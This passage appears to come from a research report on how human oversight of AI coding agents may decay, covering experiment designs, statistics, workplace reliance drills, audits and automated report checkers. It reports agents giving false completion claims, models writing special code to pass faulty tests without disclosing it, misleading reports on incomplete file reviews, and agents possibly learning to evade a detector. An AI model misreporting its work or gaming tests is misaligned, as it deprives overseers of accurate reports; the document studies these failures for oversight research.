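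An objection should count as a detection only if the person names the false claim. Otherwise someone who objects for a bad reason gets credit for luck. The researchers also need to count false alarms, because overseers can keep catching errors while rejecting more correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this when it tested language models as overseers. Longer records of how the work was done didn't stop the models from catching planted errors, but they made the models reject 21 percentage points more of the correct work. Studies of people have used similar designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mixed flawed and error-free AI drafts and scored missed errors separately from false alarms. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a quiz study that did the same with chatbot answers and measured sensitivity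 and response bias.

Four planted misreports are too few to give a useful d' for each person, so it's better to fit one model to everyone's decisions:

z(probability of objecting) = −c + d'x

where x is +½ for a false report and −½ for an accurate one. The researchers let c and d' differ between the groups and allow for differences between people and between reports. For this calculation any objection counts, since a false alarm can't have a right reason.

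Participants should also state the probability that each decision is correct. A scale from "guessing" to "certain" can't show whether someone is overconfident, because it isn't clear what percentage "fairly certain" means. Trattner suggests the Brier score, (p − Y)², where p is the stated probability and Y is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Software should record the time participants actively spend on each report, because METR found that developers' time records became unreliable when they ran several agents at once.

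### A test in which everyone must check

If the heavy group catches fewer misreports in the fifth week, its members may have lost skill or may have checked less. To separate these explanations, the final test uses new reports and pays participants a small amount for correct answers. In one half of the test, participants must choose and run a check before they decide. In the other half, the software shows them the relevant log entries, and they only have to say whether the report matches.

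| Ordinary test | Chooses own check | Sees relevant entries | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy group worse | No difference | No difference | They check less often |
| Heavy group worse | Heavy group worse | No difference | They choose less useful checks |
| Heavy group worse | Heavy group worse | Heavy group worse | They recognise less of what they see |
| No difference | Heavy group worse | Either result | They have lost skill but make up for it, perhaps by checking more |

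This test has to come last because it teaches people to check. That alone will probably raise its scores, so researchers should compare the two groups within each test and give little weight to changes between tests. Order was also a problem in Trattner's example, where people were more accurate on the first few claims, with AI help, than on the later ones without it, but might also have been tired by then. Even when checks are compulsory, someone used to accepting reports may click through the log without reading it. The payment should make this less likely, and very short viewing times would suggest that it had happened.

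### How many people it would take

Suppose that the light group catches 40% of the planted misreports and the heavy group catches 25%. The 40% figure is close to the 39% of silent faults that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, though those were defects. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false positive in a two-sided test. The number of independent observations needed in each group is then

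n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. One person's four decisions aren't fully independent, because a careful person tends to catch more of the misreports. With m planted misreports per person and a correlation of ρ between a person's results, the number of observations must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four misreports and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.6, so each group needs 149 × 1.6 ≈ 238 observations, or about 60 people. If 30% drop out, researchers must recruit 60 / 0.7 ≈ 86 people per group.

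| Fall in detection rate | Within-person correlation | People per group | Recruits per group with 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 25% | 0.05 | 43 | 62 |
| 40% to 25% | 0.2 | 60 | 86 |
| 40% to 25% | 0.5 | 94 | 135 |
| 40% to 30% | 0.2 | 142 | 203 |

The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, but the silent-fault experiment suggests that it isn't too optimistic. Of the 35 people with results for two silent faults, 16 fixed exactly one. We would expect about 17 if the two results were unrelated, so the estimated correlation is only about 0.05. The true correlation could easily be higher, because the sample was small and because differences between the faults and feedback between rounds would both have lowered the estimate.

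Even with eight planted misreports per person, each group still needs 45 people, and participants would have more chances to notice a pattern. If everyone saw the same four misreports, the result might apply only to those four, so researchers should draw each person's misreports from a pool of perhaps 40. The formula ignores this variation, and Trattner recommends simulating the whole experiment, including differences between items, before choosing a sample size.

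Sixty people per group would probably be too few to both detect a fall in detection and explain it. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a drop in the detection rate from 40% to 25% would lower d' by about 0.42, but uncertainty in the false-alarm rate also adds to the uncertainty in d'.

### Traps, rarity and changing tools

Participants may start to expect traps, as one did in the silent-fault experiment after seeing their results. It helps to withhold feedback until the end and to put several accurate reports between the planted misreports, since catching one may make people look harder at the next report. Afterwards, researchers can ask participants whether and when they suspected anything. They can also analyse each person's first planted misreport separately, because they could not have caught one before it.

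Planting misreports also makes them more common. In experiments on labelling images, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. A test with four false reports in 20 is realistic for agents that misreport often, but not for one that misreports 4% of the time. Both groups face the same rate, so the comparison is still fair, but it may understate an effect that appears mainly when misreports are rare. Researchers could match the 4% rate by planting one misreport among 25 reports for each person, but each group would then need 149 people before dropout, not 60.

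Some misreports will be much harder to catch than others, as the silent faults were. Assigning reports at random keeps one group from getting an easier set, and a pilot can identify misreports that everybody or nobody catches so that they can be removed.

AI models will probably change during a six-week experiment. Recorded runs keep the agent constant within the study, but many participants will use newer agents at their jobs. Some people in the light-use group may delegate to AI all day at work, and enough of them would hide a real effect. Researchers should ask about outside use every week and consider tasks in a programming language that participants don't otherwise use. Even then, the agent studied may be out of date by the time people read the results.

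Dropout can bias the result as well as shrink the sample. If the keenest AI users leave the light group because they dislike working without help, the people who remain may be more careful than those in the heavy group, and reliance will appear to lower detection even if it doesn't. Researchers should invite everyone to the tests, including people who stopped doing the weekly tasks, and analyze them in their original groups. In Trattner's example, 14% did not return after about a week, so planning for 30% dropout over six weeks seems reasonable.

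### Consent and debriefing

The experiment requires showing people false statements without saying which ones are false. Before anyone agrees to take part, researchers can still explain that the study examines how people work with an AI agent, that some of its reports will be inaccurate, and that they will withhold some details until the end. This warning may make participants more alert than usual, but it affects both groups equally.

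All the work should take place on practice projects so that nobody releases faulty software because of a planted misreport. Trattner advises against removing AI help from real high-stakes decisions when people would normally be entitled to it, and the same caution applies to adding false reports. After the last test, the researchers should show participants each misreport they received beside the log entry that disproves it, and say which ones the agent wrote itself and which ones the researchers planted. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data. If the heavy group has learned less, the researchers should also offer its members the practice they missed. If someone needs a correction before the last test, the researchers should give it then, even if it could affect the final results.

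### Which results would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis predicts that the heavy group will catch fewer misreports in the ordinary test. If that group clearly caught more, perhaps because reading more reports had taught people what to look for, the result would count against the hypothesis. So would a difference too small to matter, if the estimate was precise enough.

A statistically insignificant difference doesn't meet that standard by itself. Suppose 60 people in each group complete the test and both groups catch 40%. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −11 to +11 percentage points, which would rule out the predicted 15-point fall but not a 10-point one. To have an 80% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than 10 points, researchers would need about 165 people per group before dropout. They should choose this margin before seeing the data.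 Even with 474 people returning, Trattner's example couldn't establish whether two ways of presenting AI help were equivalent to within five points.

Some results would support only part of the hypothesis. If the heavy group caught fewer misreports but its d' hadn't changed, its members would only have become more reluctant to object. If they did worse only when checking was optional, that would be evidence that they were checking less and hadn't lost skill.

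Finding no effect after four weeks would also be weak evidence against a loss that takes years. De Jong points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session and so can't show whether people keep their independent judgement. If enough participants were willing to stay, researchers could repeat the ordinary test after six months, with new reports and the same assigned shares of work, to give a slow decline more time to appear.

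## How could the feedback loop be tested in real workplaces?

A six-week laboratory experiment could show whether heavy reliance lowers detection, but not whether the whole feedback loop occurs. The researchers decide how much work each group hands over, so participants can't give more work to an agent that seems reliable. The agent also stays the same throughout because its runs are recorded, and accepting a false report has no real consequences. In a workplace, the loop would develop over months or years, among people who have deadlines and code to maintain and whose models keep changing.

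In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) criticize most measures of reliance for recording only a single decision to accept or reject an AI's advice. They want researchers to track how reliance develops and its effects, sometimes weeks later. Public records of AI failures are a poor substitute. Ibrahim and colleagues had language models classify 1,339 reported incidents and found that the number involving overreliance had grown over a decade, but so had the use of AI. These records also omit misreports that nobody noticed.

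### Reliance drills

The most direct workplace test is to plant an error in an AI's output and see whether the user catches it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a routine exercise, similar to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In the paper, a person is over-reliant if they follow an AI's advice on a problem they would solve better alone.

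The investigators first choose an error, which they can introduce by editing the AI's answer by hand or by secretly instructing the model to give a convincing wrong one. The error must make the answer worse than the person's own would have been, without being too obvious. In the paper's main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical mistake.

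Doctors may know that drills happen, but only the investigators know when. A doctor passes by recognising and rejecting the mistake. If the doctor tries to send the email, the investigators flag them as potentially over-reliant.

To prevent harm, the email system blocks sending during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply. In fields such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment. Afterwards, the investigators correct any harm and explain the exercise to the doctor. They also watch for side effects, such as staff becoming anxious, doctors rejecting good advice, or people switching to AI tools that nobody monitors. Doctors who fail a drill get a warning the first time and a training course if they fail repeatedly.

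Investigators could add a false claim to an AI's work report, such as that the final tests had passed, without changing the action log or the code. A developer who believed the claim might release the code, so the software would have to block the release.

No organisation seems to have published results from a workplace reliance drill. Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial with about 150 medical students but reported no data. The nearest parallel to their email example is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. According to epocrates, the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, so they presumably edited some without fixing the error.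 The errors were medical, so the simulation did not test whether doctors would notice an AI misreporting its own work.

### False guns and wrong lines of code

Airports have planted errors in real work for years. Their X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether it had added an image. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

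In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport, where a system added images of prohibited items to 2.9% of bags. The records covered 728 screeners and 1,199,838 planted images. The researchers compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners caught the items in 79% of the tests. For screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher.

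Planted errors can therefore measure something real, but the scores are hard to interpret. Screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items, perhaps because some of the images looked artificial. Their scores also rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. The records didn't include usable false-alarm rates, so higher scores could also mean that screeners had become more willing to raise an alarm.

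Screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 images each, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. At the rate Hunter and colleagues suggest, a doctor who sends 40 AI-drafted emails a day, 220 days a year, would face about nine drills a year. If doctors' scores were equally noisy, each doctor would need 11 years of drills to reach the same reliability. A hospital with 200 such doctors would collect about 1,760 results a year, enough to follow its overall detection rate but not to judge individuals.

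Airports show screeners fake images of threats partly to keep them alert when real threats are rare. Such tests make the feedback loop harder to study, because keeping people alert weakens the decline in detection that the tests are supposed to measure. Researchers could randomly test some teams more often than others and see whether detection declines more slowly in the teams tested more.

Researchers can also plant errors through programming tools. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a code-completion tool that suggests one line at a time and occasionally offers one that doesn't fit, such as a line that makes a counter go down when it should go up. They tested it on 55 students in one programming class without telling them about these attention checks beforehand. Students failed a check if they accepted the line and didn't immediately change or delete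 it.

Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more checks (a correlation of .73). Much of this correlation is built into the measure, because students fail a check by accepting a suggestion. A student who ignored every suggestion would pass every check without judging any of them. Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but this correlation (−.26) could be chance in a group this small. Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, perhaps because they accepted lines quickly and tested them afterwards. A workplace drill should therefore give people time to find a false claim after they accept a report.

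### A design for each link

No single workplace study would isolate every link in the loop, but companies could combine several kinds of evidence.

| Design | Link it tests | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a stronger model to teams at different times | A better AI gets more work and less checking | The new model may misreport less often |
| Compare work during service outages | People who hand over more get worse at checking | People put off hard tasks until the service returns |
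| Audit accepted reports at random | People who check less catch fewer misreports | The misreports themselves may become harder to spot |
| Record review time and objections | People who hand over more check a smaller share | Reviewers may get faster with practice |
| Show audit results to some teams only | An AI looks more reliable when people catch fewer of its misreports | The results may simply remind people to check |

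For the staggered introduction, suppose a company has 12 teams and moves three of them, chosen at random, to a stronger model every two months. For six months it can compare teams that have the new model with teams still waiting for it.

Checking may drop as soon as a team switches models, as it did among Dell'Acqua's recruiters when they had a more accurate AI. If the feedback loop is real, checking should also keep falling over the following months, even though the model stays the same. To test this, the company would have to prevent other model updates during the study. Giving every team planted misreports from the same pool would show whether people had changed, since the planted ones wouldn't improve with the model. With only 12 teams, however, the company could detect only a large effect.

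Outages of the agent are useful because users don't choose when they happen, and a company can see how well people review code or find bugs without it. If handing over work erodes skill, people whose use of the agent grew most during the year should do worse in later outages than in earlier ones, compared with colleagues whose use stayed the same. People might put off hard tasks until the agent returns, so the company could keep short review exercises ready for the next outage. These exercises would test the skills needed to check the agent's work, but not whether people use those skills when the agent is back.

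Ordinary work records would be easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, and whether their review time doesn't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex. But the weak result for viewing time in the student experiment suggests that time alone is a poor measure of attention. Another possible sign that reviewers have stopped checking the work is that they stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise. A further proposal is to check whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as users tire, which could help show whether careless approvals are training the AI.

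### Why fewer objections prove nothing

Suppose users object to 10% of an agent's reports in January and 4% in June. The agent may have improved, users may be checking less, or they may have learned that objecting achieves nothing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, evidence or authority to change the outcome. So a company should also record what happened after each objection.

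*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for overseeing AI that builds and tests software, recommends comparing how often people override the machine with how often it is wrong. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. This test is fair only over many cases. If 1% of reports are false, a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to override in 50 reports, but less than a 1% chance in 500.

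A company can learn the actual error rate by having an auditor compare a random sample of accepted reports with the action logs. The invented figures below cover 1,000 reports in each period and assume that every objection is correct.

| Situation | False reports | Caught by users | Missed | Detection rate | False reports expected in an audit of 200 accepted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 22 |
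| June, better AI | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 8 |
| June, weaker checking | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% | 33 |
| June, some of both | 120 | 40 | 80 | 33% | 17 |

The audit can distinguish the three versions of June, but the objection rate can't, because users object to 40 reports in each. If the audit finds 33 false reports among the 200 it checks, then about 158 of the 960 accepted reports (16.5%) are false. Users therefore caught 40 of about 198 false reports, a detection rate of 20%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate would be between roughly 16% and 26%. If the audit found only eight false reports, the range would be 35% to 67%.

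In the last row, users catch only a third of false reports, down from half in January. This decline is easy to miss because the audit also finds fewer false reports than it did in January.

Some objections to AI reports are wrong, so auditors should sample rejected reports as well as accepted ones. The auditors shouldn't know who accepted a report or when. They can also miss misreports, and if they use AI, their checking may weaken over time. Planting a few known misreports in the audit sample would reveal both problems.

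Even a genuine fall in the detection rate doesn't prove that people have become careless, because a better agent may stop making obvious false claims while still making subtle ones. Planting misreports of constant difficulty can help distinguish these explanations. If users catch as many of the planted misreports as before, the real ones have probably become harder to spot.

Auditors need good records. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) describes an exercise in which reviewers try to reconstruct one AI-influenced decision from its file. Unlike in a reliance drill, no errors are planted. The file should contain the AI's output, any human edits, and the model version and instructions in force at the time. Without the version, auditors can't tell a change in the agent from a change in its users.

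*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track the share of AI-generated code and analyses with defects, broken down by how much human oversight the work received. The paper rates this as the most laborious of its oversight measures for companies. The breakdown could also mislead, because people probably review the riskiest work most closely. Heavily reviewed work might then contain more defects even though the reviews helped. Choosing at random which work gets extra review would avoid this problem.

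Audits could also help test whether an agent looks more reliable when its misreports go unnoticed, the one link in the loop supported only by theory. A company could audit every team but show the results to only half of them, chosen at random. The other teams would know only about the misreports they had caught themselves. If the loop works as proposed, those teams should underestimate how often the agent misreports, then give it more work and check less of it. Some of the difference might arise because seeing audit results reminds teams to check, so a third set of teams could receive a reminder without any figures.

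### Surveillance, gaming and escaped errors

Measuring how well employees oversee AI requires monitoring them, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Chan and colleagues note that continuous monitoring is less acceptable for people than for AI agents. The European Union already requires extra training for baggage screeners who score too low on planted images, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. TSA's *Covert Testing* describes the US airport security agency's smuggling tests as a measure of the whole system, not of individual officers. That approach is a better model for studying the feedback loop, because the research needs only group results.

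Rewarding or penalizing individuals for their results would also distort the data. If a company rewards long reviews or frequent objections, people can leave the log open while they do something else, or object to trivial wording. Colleagues may warn each other about drills or learn what a planted claim looks like. Reporting only team results would reduce these incentives but not remove them, since managers also want their teams to look good.

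The worst outcome would be a planted error reaching a real product. Even if the company blocks the release, another agent may read the false report and build on it. The company would therefore need to keep that report away from other agents, list every planted claim, and withdraw each one automatically after a set time. It would also need to keep drills out of urgent work, such as repairing a system that customers are using.

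Airports have found that when a screener raises an alarm and learns that the system added no test image, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A developer who objects to an AI's claim and learns that it wasn't part of a drill could make the same mistake and accept a real misreport.

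## What could keep detection from falling?

Some proposed remedies get people to check more often or make a check more likely to expose a misreport. Others have software do the checking or reduce the number of misreports. Researchers have tested several of them, but mostly on wrong answers, not on false accounts of an agent's work. The remedies also differ in how much effort they require from users, which matters because the users who most need help have largely stopped checking and will make the least effort.

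### Getting people to check

The best-known way to prompt a check is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts people before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only on request. The study analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute.

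The simulated AI was right about three-quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with a forcing design, compared with 8% when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Even with these designs, people followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, down from 64%.

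People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their trust in the designs and their desire to use them weren't significantly lower. However, people who were keener to use a system tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore pick one where more errors go unnoticed.

Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

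*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* studied a task closer to agent work. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft based on it. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to imagine a key step changing, some did both, and some got no prompt. People accepted fewer faulty plans with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt, but neither prompt, alone or combined, differed significantly from having none. However, a statistical model in the same paper shows the assumptions prompt making people less accurate. That model also reverses which tasks were hard, so the researchers may have coded its outcome backwards.

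In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process" and another said it was more work than expected, but only one of the 12 preferred having no prompt.

Committing to an answer first is harder with work reports, because users don't know what an agent did until they read the report. Before opening it, they could instead write down what evidence they would accept, such as "a test that issues a refund", so that they have something specific to look for. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking similar questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Neither idea has been tested on misreports.

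These prompts would probably do little for someone who has largely stopped checking, because they can sit through a pause or type anything into a box. Claude Code's permission requests also force a pause, and most testers approved a dangerous command when one appeared. Mitchell and colleagues argue that enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks keep working as a person's judgement declines, because they don't depend on it. That seems right for fatigue, but users who are well rested may still not check the log.

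### Making a check more revealing

Users may check more if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking which of 221 files the agent opened is much faster than reading them all, but only if the user can find that information quickly.

Yang and colleagues propose that reports state, for each important claim, which version of the work it concerns, the conditions of any test, the record that supports it and what remains unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then reported that it "should start normally", but it hung on the user's next attempt. A better report would have given the test result and said that nobody had tried the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues haven't tested how such reports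 affect readers.

The closest user study tested HANSEL, a system that shows users the web pages an agent relied on, with the relevant parts highlighted. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 people to check eight answers, half of them wrong, and correct them if necessary. Each person checked four answers with HANSEL and four with a standard interface that linked to the pages the agent had visited. Both interfaces also listed the agent's steps. When people reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the standard interface, and they reported less effort with HANSEL. When the agent was wrong, they reached the right answer in 19 of 28 cases (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) with the standard interface, a difference that could easily be chance. The redesigned review interface described earlier also saved time without helping people catch more wrong answers.

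HANSEL also changed where people looked. In the successful attempts with the standard interface, some people began by redoing the task themselves, but nobody using HANSEL did. HANSEL's language model found 86% of the pages the researchers considered relevant, so someone who checks only the pages it finds will sometimes miss the evidence they need.

Links to evidence work well for checking an AI's claim that something happened. To check a claim that it read every file, the user needs a list of all the files that shows which ones lack evidence of being read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a system that splits a request into requirements and shows the evidence from the log beside each one. A requirement without evidence should be easy to spot. The log also has to be trustworthy. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that the descriptions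 it reviewed didn't establish that tampering with the log would be evident.

Agents can also state what they did not do. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass. In 55 cases the model passed anyway by writing special code to fit the faulty test. When Ghosh asked for a final report covering the changes and anything the user should know, the models disclosed this in all 55 cases. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had disclosed it in none of 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no message.

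Asking agents about their work doesn't always produce an accurate report. Smyth and colleagues also asked agents how they had scoped their file reviews, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. A likely reason for the difference is that writing special code is a single deliberate act, while unread files leave nothing in the agent's context to show that the review was incomplete.

Users can probably believe agents that admit they failed or only partly finished. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of their work on building and improving other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, although with so few reports the true rate of contradiction could be as high as 13%. Users with little time should therefore focus on checking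 claims that everything is finished.

Users who read reports but never open logs can learn of a problem from an admission in the report, but not from a link they don't follow. For users who barely read the report, the software would have to act on the admission, for example by blocking a code release while the report lists a skipped test.

### Handing the check to software

Software can compare every report with its log, however little the user checks. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to do this claim by claim. It looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in other reports, such as a test result credited to the wrong version, and gives evidence for each verdict. When one agent claimed to have built "infinite scroll", FaithDetector flagged the claim because users had to press a "Load more" button.

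As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs with a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims. They had usable material for 419 real reports and scored 2,356 claims from 409 of them. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags:

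F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation gives an F1 for faithful claims, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, so its macro-F1 is higher than its score on unfaithful claims, which users most need to catch. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
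|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Alarms that were right | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector's result is the most promising for any of the remedies, because it comes from real misreports. But the scoring left out claims that the researchers couldn't settle, which may be the hardest to judge. The researchers' labels may also share some of the detector's errors. All the reports came from public projects, so we don't know how well it performs on private company projects. No one gave the same reports to people, so we also can't say whether FaithDetector beats a careful reader.

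Other automated checks give mixed results. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the records caught 27. The judge did just as well from the final report alone, but only because the agents had confessed in it, so this is little evidence that it would catch cheating that a report hides. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analyses, three AI judges assessed the agents' reports. They agreed only moderately with human experts and disagreed with one another.

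A log may also not be enough to show whether the work does what the report claims. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a checker that runs the code accompanying agent-written research papers and compares the results with the papers' claims. The checker stops when it has checked every claim or used up its budget, so some claims may remain untested.

### Does reliance move to the checker?

The best evidence that people would rely on an automated checker comes from the experiment described earlier. People accepted far more false answers when Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each one. These people also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article, although they didn't trust the explanations any more than the article.

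A checker could leave many users better off even if they stop looking for errors themselves. Suppose a user catches 40% of false claims unaided, then starts investigating only what the checker flags. If it flags 87% of false claims and the user recognises each one as false, their detection rate more than doubles. A user who caught 95% unaided would do worse by relying on the checker this way. Someone who had already stopped checking would gain the most, provided they investigated the flagged claims.

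As agents improve, a larger share of a detector's alarms may be false. About a fifth of the claims in FaithDetector's test were unfaithful. If only 2% were, and its error rates stayed the same, just 44% of its alarms would be right. Users who find that most alarms are false may start dismissing them, as people do with permission requests. Yang and colleagues suggest returning problems to the agent while it is still working, which would spare users some alarms, but nobody has tested how this would affect the agent's later claims.

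A person still has to decide whether an alarm is right and whether the agent did what the person wanted. Yang and colleagues also say that a responsible reviewer should verify the evidence before deciding on deployment or security. That includes confirming that the evidence is about the right version, which it wasn't in the production health check described earlier. Someone should also audit some of the reports that the checker passed, since it raises no alarm when it misses a misreport.

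### Training agents to admit failure

More honest agents would help even people who never check. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 a ready-made record of a coding session, with failures that a user would probably miss, and asked it to summarise the work. The model left these failures out of its summary only 3.7% of the time. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for the model, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that its honesty improved considerably, especially in agent work. He also notes that it became somewhat less resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and suspects that Anthropic had removed training on such attacks to avoid teaching dishonesty.

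These results don't seem to carry over to every kind of report. Opus 5, a later model, misled users in 59% of its incomplete file reviews. Unlike a failed test, an unopened file doesn't appear in the record the model is summarising, so the model has to compare what it did with what the user asked for before it can report the gap.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's reports separately from its work. An evaluator would compare an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report based on the same record of work. All three would get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one would get full credit for reporting. The cautious report matters because an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to say very little. In the tooltip case described earlier, the agent should still report the places it updated and flag the one it didn't, instead of withdrawing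 the whole claim.

A detector could provide this feedback at scale, but Yang and colleagues warn that agents might learn to evade it. Training against FaithDetector could then produce more of the claims it misses. Its users would see fewer alarms and have no reason to suspect the reports it doesn't flag. Developers would need to test the trained agents with people or checkers that had no part in the training. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such training makes reports more faithful without making the work worse.
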